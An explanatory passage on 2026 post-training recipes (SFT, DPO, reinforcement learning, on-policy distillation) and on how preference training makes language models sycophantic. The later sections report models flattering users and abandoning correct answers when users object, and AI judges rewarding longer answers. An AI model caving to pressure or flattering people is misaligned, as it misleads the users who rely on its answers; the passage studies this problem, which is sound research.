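Ettinger and colleagues found that a DPO model trained to be concise at first scored lower on maths than a wordier one, but improved more steadily during reinforcement learning and ended up better. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports that SFT adds useful information and makes a model more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, but can also shift it away from its own way of writing and make its samples less coherent. Its developers alternate short rounds of SFT with reinforcement learning.

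Published checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may understate how well demonstrations can work, because a developer preparing a model for reinforcement learning has reason to release an SFT version that is worse than SFT could have made it.

### Recipes in 2026

The newest recipes still include SFT, though not always as the first step. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists SFT, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, with rewards from reward models, automatic checks and RLHF. *Limite 1B* describes distillation from a teacher, then DPO, followed by SFT and reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage.

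*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs further from the older pattern. DeepSeek trained specialist models with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then used on-policy distillation in place of the mixed reinforcement-learning stage in its previous recipe. The student model generates answers, and the teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each next token. The student still learns by imitation, but from text that contains its own mistakes, much as in the robotics remedy for accumulating errors. This stage needs no comparisons, but any preferences that shaped the teacher pass to the student.

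In the most open recipes, AI judgements have largely replaced human comparisons. Meta and Anthropic paid people to choose between answers in 2022 and 2023. For Olmo 3's Instruct models, GPT-4.1 judged about half of the comparisons, and most of the rest were decided by the size of the model that wrote each answer. The developers still used informal "vibe tests" to help choose which candidate models to keep, both after SFT and at the end of training, so human preferences influenced even the SFT checkpoints. The shift is also incomplete elsewhere, since *Muse Glimmer 30B* still names human feedback among its objectives and uses some human-written data in SFT.

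### Flattery and other ways of pleasing the judge

Training on preferences can teach a model to please people instead of being right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. One likely cause of flattery is that judges prefer answers that agree with them, so the reward model learns to reward agreement.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found another way for sycophancy to arise that needs no such judge. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model could answer correctly, then objected with one of 11 user messages, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Olmo 3 7B Instruct switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the final reinforcement learning.

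Most of the increase came from the delta-learning pairs. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. When one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_{\text{preferred}}(y)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y)}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the model in question would write answer $y$. Anything the stronger model does more often earns a positive reward, whether it is careful reasoning or caving in. For caving in, the reward is roughly $\ln 22.5$, or 3.1. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs from different teachers, and this log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in how often the students gave in. With the original delta-learning pairs, the rate was 35%. With the labels swapped, so that the tiny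 model's answers were the preferred ones, it fell to 0.6%.

SFT on the preferred answers alone increased flattery less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that learn from pairs increased it at least as much as DPO. This is an advantage for demonstrations, because a model that imitates a flattering teacher picks up some of the habit, but one that learns from the contrast between that teacher and a less flattering model can pick up much more.

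DPO doesn't always increase flattery, however. In Tülu 3 8B, where a GPT judge compared answers from a wide pool of models, the flattery rate fell slightly from SFT to DPO. It more than doubled when the researchers replaced those pairs with delta-learning pairs. Which models write the answers seems to matter as much as the training method.

AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers, and larger models tend to write them. In a fifth of the Olmo 3 pairs, the preferred answer was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on some benchmarks, but the developers almost always liked its answers better.

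Meta's comparisons of Llama 2's chat model with ChatGPT show how much the choice of judge can matter. The Llama 2 model won comfortably when scored by Meta's own reward models. With GPT-4 as the judge, its lead was smaller, though its win rate stayed above 60%. Human raters, who saw a different set of prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons, called 31.5% ties, and preferred ChatGPT in nearly a third.

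The flattery in Olmo 3's comparisons was much harder to see than biased lengths, which are easy to measure. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs contained more than one turn of conversation. A user corrected a fact in just 11 of them, each time with good reason to want an update. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to flattery, but the trained model gave in to users almost as often as before.
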